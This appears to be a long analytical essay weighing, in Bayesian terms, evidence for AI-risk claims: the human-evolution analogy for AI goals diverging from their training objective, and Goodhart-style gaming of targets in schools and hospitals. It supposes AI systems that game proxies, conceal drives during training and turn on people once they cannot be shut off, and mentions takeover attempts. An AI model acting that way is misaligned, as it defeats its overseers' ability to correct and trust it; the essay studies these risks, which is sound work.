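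A commenter later supplied a prediction closer to what Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often convert one chemical into another and back again, which wastes energy. If they use resources efficiently, we should be able to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses reactions whose ingredients are worth more than their products. The commenter had not seen a test of this. If the prediction held, it would show that the theory applies to something very unlike a human, but it would provide little evidence about machines.

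Yudkowsky does give some weight to forecasts. In another of the dialogues, he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky counted it as some evidence for Dario Amodei's view of AI progress because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it".

### Can a theory be too deep to need evidence?

A commenter called dxu went further than Yudkowsky, arguing that someone who understands certain theories well enough can no longer coherently imagine them false. In dxu's example, a person who understands Noether's theorem, which connects conserved quantities to symmetries in the laws of physics, sees that the conservation of energy can't be removed without changing those laws. A beginner may still imagine a universe just like ours in which energy is not conserved. In such cases, dxu said, a complaint about missing advance predictions should carry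 little weight.

If dxu is right about expected utility theory, a person who fully understands it gives it a probability of 1, or very nearly. Nothing can raise a probability of 1, and P(E|not-H) has no clear value when not-H is impossible. So no evidence, including human behaviour and evolution, can confirm the theory for her. The theory doesn't need the old evidence, and we can't cite that evidence as support for it.

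The uncertainty then moves to whether the theory applies. Noether's theorem proves only that laws with a particular symmetry conserve energy. We need observation to tell whether our universe has such laws, and dxu acknowledged that one could attack the conclusion there. Likewise, it may be certain that any agent whose choices meet particular conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but uncertain whether a given AI system meets them. Someone who is certain of the theorem and gives a probability of 0.5 that the system meets its conditions should give 0.5 to the conclusion that the system behaves this way for that reason. Yudkowsky said in a later comment that the proper question was how we know that the thing in the world "ends up looking like it's close to the abstraction".

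Yudkowsky's own record includes an example of how this can go wrong. In 2008 he argued that AI could become far more capable by improving itself, but much of the progress since then came from training systems with far more computing power. In the dialogue with Ngo, he said that his argument was not false within its domain, but that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo answered that such an argument usually contains an unstated premise that nothing else will make the theory less relevant. If that premise is false, so is the conclusion about the world.

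Being unable to imagine a theory false is also an imperfect sign that it is true. For about two thousand years, most mathematicians believed that physical space had to be Euclidean, an assumption that general relativity drops. An alternative can be hard to imagine because a proof rules it out, as with Noether's theorem, or just because the theory has long been familiar, and the two can feel the same.

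*Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* reaches a related conclusion about economics, which relies on similar theory. It argues that economists' need for successful forecasts depends on whether they are already committed to orthodox economic theory, and that those who are not should often demand such forecasts. Ngo seems to be in roughly that position, since dxu's argument gives no reason for confidence to someone who does not yet share the understanding it appeals to.

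### Dangers with few early signs

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, made a similar complaint about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It seemed to him that several people there put the probability of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless there was a global pause, while he put it below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model of the world justifies such confidence should be able to use it to predict something new, which others could check, about the years before the catastrophe. He knew of no major prediction of theirs in 20 years that had come true.

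One reply was that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without predicting its moves. Barnett agreed that this is true in some cases, such as chemical reactions that settle into a stable state, but said that chemists have strong evidence about where those reactions end. He had seen no comparable argument that the arrival of very capable AI leads to one particular outcome. Another commenter pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky before it hits.

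Another reply was that some dangers would give few early signs, and are dangerous partly for that reason. This defence is legitimate, and its effect can be calculated. Let W be a clear warning, such as a failed attempt by an AI system to take control, and let C be the catastrophe claim. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | P(W if C is true) | P(W if C is false) | Ratio if W happens | Ratio if it does not |
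|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few early signs expected | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Near misses expected | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 |

A period without warnings barely counts against C on the first set of assumptions, but cuts the odds of C to a third on the second. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog holds a view closer to the second. According to *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he expects near misses before an AI system could kill everyone, and gives a 60% chance that people would respond by shutting such systems down if earlier safeguards had failed.

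So the reply explains why a lack of early signs wouldn't refute C, but it doesn't make C probable. Anyone who is highly confident in C and expects few early signs needs other grounds for that confidence, so their case depends more on old facts such as human evolution and gamed targets.

Another commenter observed that if people at MIRI have grown more confident because of something they saw, such as the success of language models, they must have thought it more probable if they were right than if they were wrong. The failure of language models would then have had to lower their confidence, so their view did make a prediction, even if nobody had written it down. If people don't estimate how probable C made an event until after it has happened, they can choose the version of C that fits it best, so the estimate needs the same averaging as any other accommodation.

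## How much does the gap between human goals and genetic fitness confirm?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that there are only two major datapoints on general intelligence, natural selection and humans. Natural selection produced humans, and the evolutionary argument for the goal-divergence claim, G, compares the two. Selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet their descendants mostly want other things. Hardly anyone disputes this, but critics question whether it tells us anything about machines. Most of their objections amount to saying that the likelihood ratio is lower.

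### What the fact is

Someone whose goal was inclusive genetic fitness would live very differently from most people. A man with that goal would donate to sperm banks as often as they let him. A couple would have as many children as they could raise to adulthood, and would help their nephews and nieces in proportion to the genes they shared. Yet even people who understand genetic fitness use contraception, and families in rich countries have fewer children than their poorer ancestors did, although they could feed more. People also still have a strong appetite for sugar and fat, which helped when both were scarce but leads to overeating and illness in cities where both are cheap.

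Biologists have an ordinary explanation for this gap. A gene for liking sweet food could spread because ancestors who ate more ripe fruit left more descendants. The gene produced the liking but no understanding of why it helped. Similarly, a hungry animal eats because it is hungry, whether or not the meal will help its genes. In 1992 the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", and Yudkowsky took up the phrase in a 2007 essay.

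The evidence, E, is therefore that people who can understand genetic fitness and could deliberately raise it do not adopt it as their goal. People can lack this goal and still reproduce successfully.

### From people to machines

Several writers have made the argument in different words, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection is an optimisation process, and it optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
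2. It produced creatures that form goals and make plans.
3. Those creatures did not acquire fitness as a goal. They acquired desires that went together with fitness in the surroundings where they evolved.
4. When their abilities and surroundings changed, acting on the desires stopped serving fitness so well.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
6. So training an AI system on an objective will often produce a system that pursues something else.

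In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky placed step 4 late in human history. He wrote that farming did not immediately break the link with fitness, but that contraception and much other new technology then arrived in one fast burst. His colleague Nate Soares stressed that apes could not have reasoned about fitness even if that had been useful, whereas people can, and they invented condoms. Jacob Cannell (2023) quotes this passage to attack it in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*.

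In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "base optimiser" for the outer process, whether selection or training, and "mesa-optimiser" for its product if that product also searches for ways to reach a goal. They also gave a reason to expect step 3. An infant whose only goal was fitness would, after stubbing a toe, have to work out how the injury affected the spread of its genes before it could decide to be more careful. Being guided by pain takes much less computation.

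Yudkowsky and Soares go well beyond step 6 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they write that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025). G requires only that divergence happens often, so the human case could support G and still give little reason to think that divergence is almost certain, or that nobody could foresee the result.

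### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk and psychology, rejects step 1. In his view, selection favours traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He gives the example of someone who breeds moths for pale wings. In one generation, copies of the gene for pale wings multiply 45-fold, and copies of the gene for dark wings 32.5-fold. These figures are the fitnesses of the two genes, but the breeder was selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to conclude that the breeder was selecting for fitness.

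In the wild, selection can also reverse direction. Pale moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and dark moths became harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, pale moths had the advantage again. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports part of Sotala's case. It argues that fitness, under each of four major definitions, can serve as a measure of the intensity of selection, and that biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

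Sotala argues that people have stayed fairly close to what selection favoured. Selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex and children, cared for their children, and had many other desires that competed for their time. People still have all of these traits. In a 2022 study, 78% of those polled either had children or wanted them. Limiting family size is not new, either. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, fieldworkers found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sotala concludes that if people stayed this close to a shifting mixture of targets, an AI system trained on one steady target might stay closer.

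One commenter replied that the moths' colours did not change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, so the changing targets had reproduction in common. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can involve similar changes. A tactic that beats weak players at the board game Go earns reward early in training but stops earning it when the opponents improve. The commenter also pointed out that step 4 does not need new desires, because the old desires remain and their consequences change. Similarly, an AI system might please people in training because of some odd drive, and the same drive might lead it to harm them once they could no longer switch it off.

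Sotala accepted this weaker argument but objected to the stronger one, that humans have departed almost completely from what evolution selected for. That distinction seems right. If training gives a system drives that its designers didn't intend, the fact that it keeps those drives is not very reassuring.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack M. Davis between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, shows how much the size of the gap depends on how we describe selection. Simplicia observes that we normally say farmers breed cows for milk, though one could insist that they breed them for fitness. If we describe nature the way we normally describe farmers, selection optimised people to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, and people largely do these things.

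The table gives illustrative probabilities for three true descriptions of human goals.

| Description | Probability if G is true | Probability if G is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not usually think about their genetic fitness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| People who understand fitness do not adopt it as their goal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| People still want most of the particular things selection favoured | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

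The first description provides almost no evidence, because nobody had defined inclusive fitness until 1964. The second, which is E, supports G, and the third counts against it. An assessment has to include all three, but because they describe the same people, multiplying their separate ratios would wrongly treat them as independent. Suppose that, for someone who already knows E, the third description has a probability of 0.6 if G is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio for the two facts together is then 3 × (0.6/0.8) = 2.25. An author who picks whichever description suits the conclusion makes the same mistake as one who picks the best-fitting version of a hypothesis after seeing the data.

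### Does the number of people count against the argument?

Cannell accepts that selection has a measure of success, something like the number of copies of a species' defining genes. He says humans have done extraordinarily well by this measure, scoring more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. If intelligence tended to pull species away from reproducing, he argues, we might find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent. We have found none, so he calls human evolution a success for alignment, meaning agreement between a system's goals and the objective that shaped it.

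A commenter objected that selection promotes genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of how the total changes. Suppose gene A helps its carriers a little and harms every member of the species a little, while gene B does the reverse. In a species that already fills its habitat, A spreads and B disappears, even if the species then dies out. By this measure, people depart from what selection favours when they could easily leave more copies of their genes and choose not to. Cannell answered that selection also operates on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

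The two sides are measuring different things, since G concerns what a system pursues and population is an outcome. A species can multiply while pursuing something other than fitness, as long as what it pursues still correlates with fitness. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a follow-up dialogue with Cannell, even includes the statement that the brain's target is "some complex individually varying proxy of fitness", which is close to step 3.

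Cannell's point matters more for the catastrophe claim, C. If human goals diverged from fitness and the species still flourished, divergence may do less damage than the argument implies. One reply is that the divergence may still be at an early stage. World fertility was about 2.3 children per woman when Cannell wrote, just above the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, and many rich countries were well below 2.1. In Davis's dialogue, Doomimir imagines people who could move their minds out of biological bodies. They would have no reason to keep their DNA, and their goals would no longer be tied to genetic fitness at all.

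### Selection and training work differently

The most influential objection concerns step 5. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that selection shaped a learning process, which then built each mind from the experiences of a single life, so selection did not train human minds in the way that developers train an AI system. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at two updates a second. In that time, selection makes one small change to the mix of genes, and what each brain learned can reach the next generation only through culture.

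Supporters of the argument often describe the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment, the period when developers put a finished system to use. In Pope's view, a modern person is instead a new training run. Her learning process is roughly the same as that of a forager 50,000 years ago, but her childhood trained it on different data. Comparing the two therefore shows that different training produces different behaviour, not that a finished system changes its goals when its surroundings change.

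Pope says that to reproduce the gap between human goals and genetic fitness, developers would have to create an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would not do this, so they have nothing to learn from the explosions.

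The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, found these conditions far too narrow. He argued that an inner learner can be dangerous whether or not anybody created it deliberately, and that the outer process only has to be too weak to control it, not billions of times weaker. He would want to know if a car company that used landmines had come to dominate the market, because that would be evidence about how far to trust manufacturers. He also doubted that the fresh-run account was reassuring. If a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems, the goals may keep changing too.

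Pope replied that an AI system's goals can only come from its training. He argued that developers choose the data and conditions of training, which determine what the system becomes, so predicting its goals means studying how it was trained. That is reasonable advice, but it answers Mowshowitz's worry only if the training turns out to be well understood.

Barnett and colleagues make a related objection, that evolution shapes brains less precisely than gradient descent, the standard training method, shapes neural networks. Selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly. They think it is more like childhood learning than like evolution. Their example is a person raised where everybody regards lending money at interest as immoral.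 One can very reliably predict that she will think so too, so in this case training produces the intended value.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives a partial answer, which is that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because developers train it until it behaves that way, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues respond that this reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

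Both have a point. Gradient descent can adjust every parameter, but it does so according to a score that usually measures outputs. Fine control over behaviour in training therefore narrows the range of goals a system could have without determining which one it has. Simplicia argues that this narrowing is large, since developers can give feedback on billions of examples, while the only feedback from natural selection is which genes become more common. That makes human evolution a poor guide to how often training fails, though it does not show that training succeeds.

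Some newer methods may also reduce the difference between AI training and evolution. Developers now train systems to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often reward only the final result. This looks more like a lifetime followed by selection than earlier training did. Important differences remain, because developers can also reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and the system, unlike a newborn, starts each problem having already learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

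### When knowing the mechanism makes the outcome redundant

Pope's cars illustrate screening off, the relation that Kinney saw between smoking statistics and explanations of cancer. One piece of information screens off another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the question at hand. An engineer who knows that the landmines caused EVO-Inc.'s cars to explode, and that her own cars have no landmines, learns nothing about her cars from how often EVO-Inc.'s explode.

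Let M be Pope's account: the way selection shapes a learning process was bound to produce a gap between human goals and fitness, and AI training does not work that way. M screens off E from G if

P(G|E and M) = P(G|M)

This holds when E is equally probable, given M, whether G is true or false. On Pope's account E was nearly certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

Even if training shared the mechanism that made human goals diverge from genetic fitness, the human outcome would add little evidence for someone who understood that mechanism well. They would already expect AI goals to diverge because of how training works. The human case is most useful to someone who doesn't know why human goals diverged or which of the causes are present in training.

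Mowshowitz argues that E must be at least some evidence. If people had turned out to pursue their genetic fitness consciously and effectively, he says, it would seem crazy not to change our expectations of AI at all. His logic is right, because the laws of probability require that if learning E was false would lower the probability of G, learning E is true must raise it.

The rise can be tiny, though. Suppose E has a probability of 0.999 if G is true and 0.99 if G is false, and G starts at 0.5. If people had turned out to pursue fitness, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, and the probability of G would have fallen to about 0.09. The actual outcome has a ratio of 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01, which raises G only to 0.502. So Mowshowitz can be right that the opposite result would have been important even if Pope is nearly right that the actual one is not. Pope did reply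 that the world Mowshowitz imagined was almost impossible.

Screening off works fully only for someone who is certain of M, and it is hard to be certain. Biologists still disagree about what made human minds unusual, and nobody understands AI training completely. Suppose a reader gives M a probability of q, whether or not G is true. If M is true, she takes E to be certain. If M is false, she gives E a probability of 0.6 if G is true and 0.2 if G is false, as before. Then

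likelihood ratio = [q + 0.6(1 − q)] / [q + 0.2(1 − q)]

The ratio is 3 when q is 0 and falls to 1 when q is 1, dropping steeply at first. If she gives Pope's account a one-in-five chance, the ratio is about 1.9, and at q = 0.375 it is 1.5. A reader can therefore lose much of the support she thought she had even if she thinks Pope's account is probably wrong.

### What would an outsider have guessed?

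To get these likelihoods from the counterfactual solution, a person has to set aside her knowledge of E. This is always awkward, and here it is close to impossible. We know from our own experience that people want food, company and sex, and we use that knowledge whenever we think about a friend, a novel or an election. Nobody can remove it and still have a recognisable picture of the world.

An alien scientist who understood natural selection but had never heard of people could make two guesses about what an intelligent species would want. She might guess that the species would come to pursue reproduction directly, because once its members understood how they reproduce, those who made reproduction their goal should have more descendants than the rest. Or she might guess that the species would keep its old instincts and use its intelligence to satisfy them, because selection makes small changes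 to animals that already feel hunger, fear and lust.

If the outsider knows only that heritable traits spread when their carriers leave more descendants, both guesses seem reasonable, and she would learn something from the human outcome. If she has also studied animals and knows how slowly selection works compared with the growth of knowledge, she will expect the instincts to remain whatever she thinks about G, so the human outcome will hardly surprise her. The more biology she knows, the closer her likelihood ratio is to 1, at least if that biology has no bearing on how developers train machines.

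We can't run this test properly, because everyone who imagines the outsider knows the answer. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia says that aliens observing early humans could have predicted that the humans' civilised descendants would care about "sex and sugar and fun". Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could, and says they could also predict that today's chatbots will come to care about things for which we have no words. Both characters know how humans turned out, so the prediction about humans may look easier to them than it was. Hindsight probably inflates the probability we assign to E on every hypothesis, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

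Breeders' mistakes suggest how hard such predictions are. According to Doomimir, people who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, instead of insects that bred less. People who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. These cases bear mostly on the proxy claim, since the breeders got a high score on what they measured. But they also suggest that an outsider with a good general theory could still be badly wrong about the details.

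Yudkowsky and Soares also make a stronger claim, that the goals of trained systems will be practically impossible to predict. They argue that nobody could have foreseen ice cream from the process of natural selection. An outsider might not have thought of ice cream, but she could have predicted a taste for sugar and fat if she knew which foods were scarce. If so, human goals diverged from fitness in a partly predictable way, which supports G but counts against the stronger claim.

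### What one lineage can show

G is a claim about how often divergence happens, and humans are only one case. One case can still provide some evidence, and a mathematical example shows how much. Let f be the fraction of systems shaped by optimisation that end up pursuing something else, and take "often" to mean more than half. Suppose that all values of f are equally likely at first, so G has a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that humans are a random draw from such systems, so for a given f, the probability of E is f.

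If G is true, f lies between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75. If G is false, f averages 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the probability of G rises to 0.75. A second independent case would raise it to 0.875. The billions of people alive are not independent cases, because they share one evolutionary history and nearly all of their genes.

*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses whether it matters that selection also produced bacteria and trees, which by some measures make up much more of life than humans do. This matters little for G, since bacteria and trees don't have goals in the relevant sense. Animals are more informative. For example, newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, but near a town they crawl towards the street lights. Many lineages therefore support the modest claim that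 a disposition that served fitness in one setting can fail in another. Only the human lineage shows what happens when a species can understand fitness and choose whether to pursue it.

Humans are arguably not even one random sample, because we are the species asking the question. A species whose intelligence led it to stop breeding would have died out and could not ask it, so cases of extreme divergence could be hidden from us. A more serious problem is that every lineage on Earth came from selection acting on genomes. If Pope and Barnett and colleagues are right that training is a different kind of process, we would learn a lot about selection from another hundred intelligent species, but not much about machines.

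### Three readings of the evidence

The dispute is therefore mostly about how far people belong in the same class as trained AI systems. The table starts from a probability of 0.5 for G and uses the earlier formula to calculate how much support passes to C, with P(C|G) = 0.3 and P(C|not G) = 0.05. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Reading | Likelihood ratio for G | P(G) after E | P(C) after E |
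|---|---|---|---|
| People are a fair sample of optimised systems | 3 | 0.75 | about 0.24 |
| They are partly comparable, or Pope's account may be right | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Pope's account is certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.175 |

P(C) was 0.175 before E, so the human case adds about six percentage points on the most favourable reading, two and a half on the middle one and nothing on Pope's. The middle reading seems the most reasonable because selection and training differ in important ways, but the reasons to expect a gap in people, such as the difficulty of calculating fitness directly, have rough counterparts in machines. Nobody has shown that the differences fully explain the human result.

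Cannell's objection could reduce the effect on C further. The formula assumes that the human case affects C only through G. Suppose instead that someone also lowers P(C|G) from 0.3 to 0.25 because the human species has flourished. On the first reading, P(C) is then 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.20, so more than half of the gain disappears. Someone who expects the link between human goals and fitness to break soon would not lower P(C|G) for this reason.

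### What did anyone discover in 2019?

Hubinger and colleagues reported nothing new about people in 2019. But on the learning-of-entailment solution, the discovery that G explains a fact everybody already knew could raise the probability of G.

Before Hubinger and colleagues published their paper, Yudkowsky had compared selection with AI development in his 2006 draft and had written about harmful inner optimisers, which he called "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison much more exact. They separated a badly chosen objective from a learned goal that fails to match the objective, and they set out conditions under which training might produce a system with goals of its own. Their paper could be a discovery for a reader who had never thought of selection and training as two examples of one kind of process, but for someone who had followed Yudkowsky since 2006, most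 of the effect on her confidence in G would have come earlier.

At least two rival accounts also explain E. Pope attributes the gap to the particular way selection shapes learning. Davis's Simplicia attributes it to how little feedback selection provides. The only feedback is which genes become more common, and accidents of the environment determine everything else, so we should expect a strange mixture of desires. Neither account needs G, because each relies on features of selection that training may lack.

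In the earlier example, learning that hypothesis G explained a fact raised G's probability, but learning that its best rival also explained the fact removed most of the increase. A reader who has read the evolutionary argument but not its critics has learned only that G explains the gap between human goals and genetic fitness. She may reasonably become more confident in G, but she should lose much of that added confidence when she learns that the rival explains the gap too.

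The rival accounts would be weaker if trained systems also had goals that differed from their training objective, because a mechanism specific to natural selection cannot explain that gap in a machine. Such a result would be new evidence about training, so the argument for AI risk would depend less on the human case.

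## How much does the gaming of targets in institutions confirm?

Human intelligence evolved only once, but governments, companies and schools have set many thousands of targets, and in a few cases researchers have measured how much gaming followed. Their results bear on the proxy claim, that strongly optimising a stand-in for a goal tends to produce high scores without achieving the goal. How strongly they support it depends largely on how many targets worked, which hardly anyone has counted.

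### From a useful tool to a law

V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article was fairly mild in its criticism of performance measures. As the accounting professor James R. Martin summarises it, Ridgway described employment interviewers whose managers judged them by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers rushed and found jobs for very few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick ones as the month ended and left harder, more urgent ones waiting. Ridgway also doubted that using several measures or combining them would solve the problem. With several measures, employees have to guess how much of one to give up for another, and when the Air Force combined its measures into one weighted score, the result was reportedly tension and low morale. Still, in a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, he called such measures "undoubtedly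 useful" and warned only against using them indiscriminately.

Goodhart's Law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure that had tracked incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the chosen measures seemed to be the worst affected. Charles Goodhart, in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), described Britain's experience after 1971 as troublesome and at times unhappy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked about a "Goodhart's Law", that statistical patterns tend to collapse when the authorities try to use them for control. In a later account, reposted on a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation".

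In the same year the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of its examples is universities, which hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. Professors can respond to that incentive without cheating, just by noticing what their employer rewards.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it monitors. In one of his examples, police forces were under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. Campbell limited his law to the United States, at least at first, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also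 mentioned indicators that seemed fairly resistant to corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index.

The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording omits both Ridgway's "indiscriminate" and Goodhart's "tend to". The claim became more absolute over four decades mostly because the wording changed, not because the evidence improved.

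Some of the most popular stories have very weak sources. The website ModelThinkers repeats that a Soviet factory was "famously said" to have made tiny, useless nails when its target was the number of nails, and huge ones when its target was their weight. Campbell also mentioned nails, but only in brackets, to illustrate a scholarly literature on Soviet industry. The story that people in Delhi bred cobras because colonial officials paid for dead ones usually circulates without a date or a document. People would probably repeat both stories whether or not they were true, so neither should change anyone's probabilities much.

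The evidence about Soviet factories is better. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes the economist Alec Nove's 1958 remark that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a director who far exceeded the plan faced a harder target the next year.

### Altered answers in Chicago

The most careful study of gaming is *Rotten Apples* (2003), in which the economists Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and other staff in Chicago schools. They had pupils' answers to every question on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classrooms with two signs of cheating: a large rise in scores that disappeared the next year, and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils. The two signs rarely appear together in honest classrooms,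 so Jacob and Levitt could estimate how common cheating was from the number of classrooms that showed both.

They concluded that serious cheating happened in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught only 4% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected three answers for a quarter of the class.

In spring 2002 the school system let them check by having pupils in more than 100 classrooms take another version of the test a few weeks after the first, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard units.

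| Classrooms | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

In reading, the classrooms suspected of cheating had gained about twice as much as the average classroom, and they lost all of the extra gain on the retest. The classrooms with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of those gains. So high scores under the same target sometimes reflected real learning, but nobody could tell when from the scores alone.

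Cheating also rose with the incentive to cheat. From 1996, Chicago could put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils who failed the test. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in average or better ones, where these penalties were little threat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, presumably because the teacher had to handle two sets of correct answers.

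### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the British government rated each English health care trust (an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services) at up to three stars, based mostly on how well it met targets, and published the ratings. Managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs, and Bevan and Hood called the system "targets and terror".

The reported results were impressive. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. In March 2003, almost nobody on English waiting lists had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The figure was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

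Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

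Across these studies, between 7% and 33% of the organisations had gamed their targets. But there was no systematic audit, and most of the evidence emerged haphazardly, so the range does not show how common gaming was across the health service. For the same reason, Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, used data from all 155 hospital trusts in England to check whether the four-hour emergency target had caused harm. They looked for reduced effort on work that the target did not measure, and for gaming that made waits look shorter than they were. Waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and Kelman and Friedman found no evidence of any of the predicted harms.

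This is hard to reconcile with some of what Bevan and Hood reported about the same target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them in time. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Edwards and Black (2023) also describe emergency departments moving patients to potentially unsuitable places just before the deadline.

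Much of the conflict may come from differences in scale. Reports from particular hospitals show that gaming happened, but data from every trust are better evidence about the average, which a few bad cases may not change much. That does not explain the survey, although patients may misjudge how long they waited. The target probably did cut waits substantially, with some gaming, and Strathern's sentence describes that outcome badly.

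### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, illustrates one with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Basketball can also illustrate the other three.

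- Regressional: the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.
- Extremal: the correlation breaks down at extreme values. The tallest people ever recorded had medical conditions that made it hard to walk.
- Causal: changing the measure does not change the goal. Thicker soles make players measure taller but do not help them score.
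- Adversarial: someone manipulates the measure for their own purposes. A candidate who wants a place on the team lies about his height.

The Chicago teachers and the ambulance trusts are adversarial cases. The other three mechanisms don't require anyone to want anything beyond a high score, so it is easier to apply them to machines as well as people.

### Why the best score is too good to be true

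The regressional effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each item's score is its true value plus a random error:

score = V + N

The value V and the error N are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and the same variance. If an item scores 4, how good is it? Since V and N have identical distributions, on average each contributes half of the total. The expected true value is therefore 2. If the variances differ, the formula is

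expected V = score × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of N)

With errors that have three times the variance of the true values, an item scoring 4 has an expected value of only 1.

Anyone who chooses the top scorer and takes the score literally will be disappointed. But she has still chosen well, because an item scoring 6 has an expected value of 3, which is higher than the 2 expected from an item scoring 4. She can also avoid the disappointment by halving every score. This is why *Embedded Agency* says regressional Goodhart seems the easiest form to beat.

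The problem is much worse if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than on a bell curve. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, 99% of errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% are gross errors with a standard deviation of 10.

| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.87 |
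| 6 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

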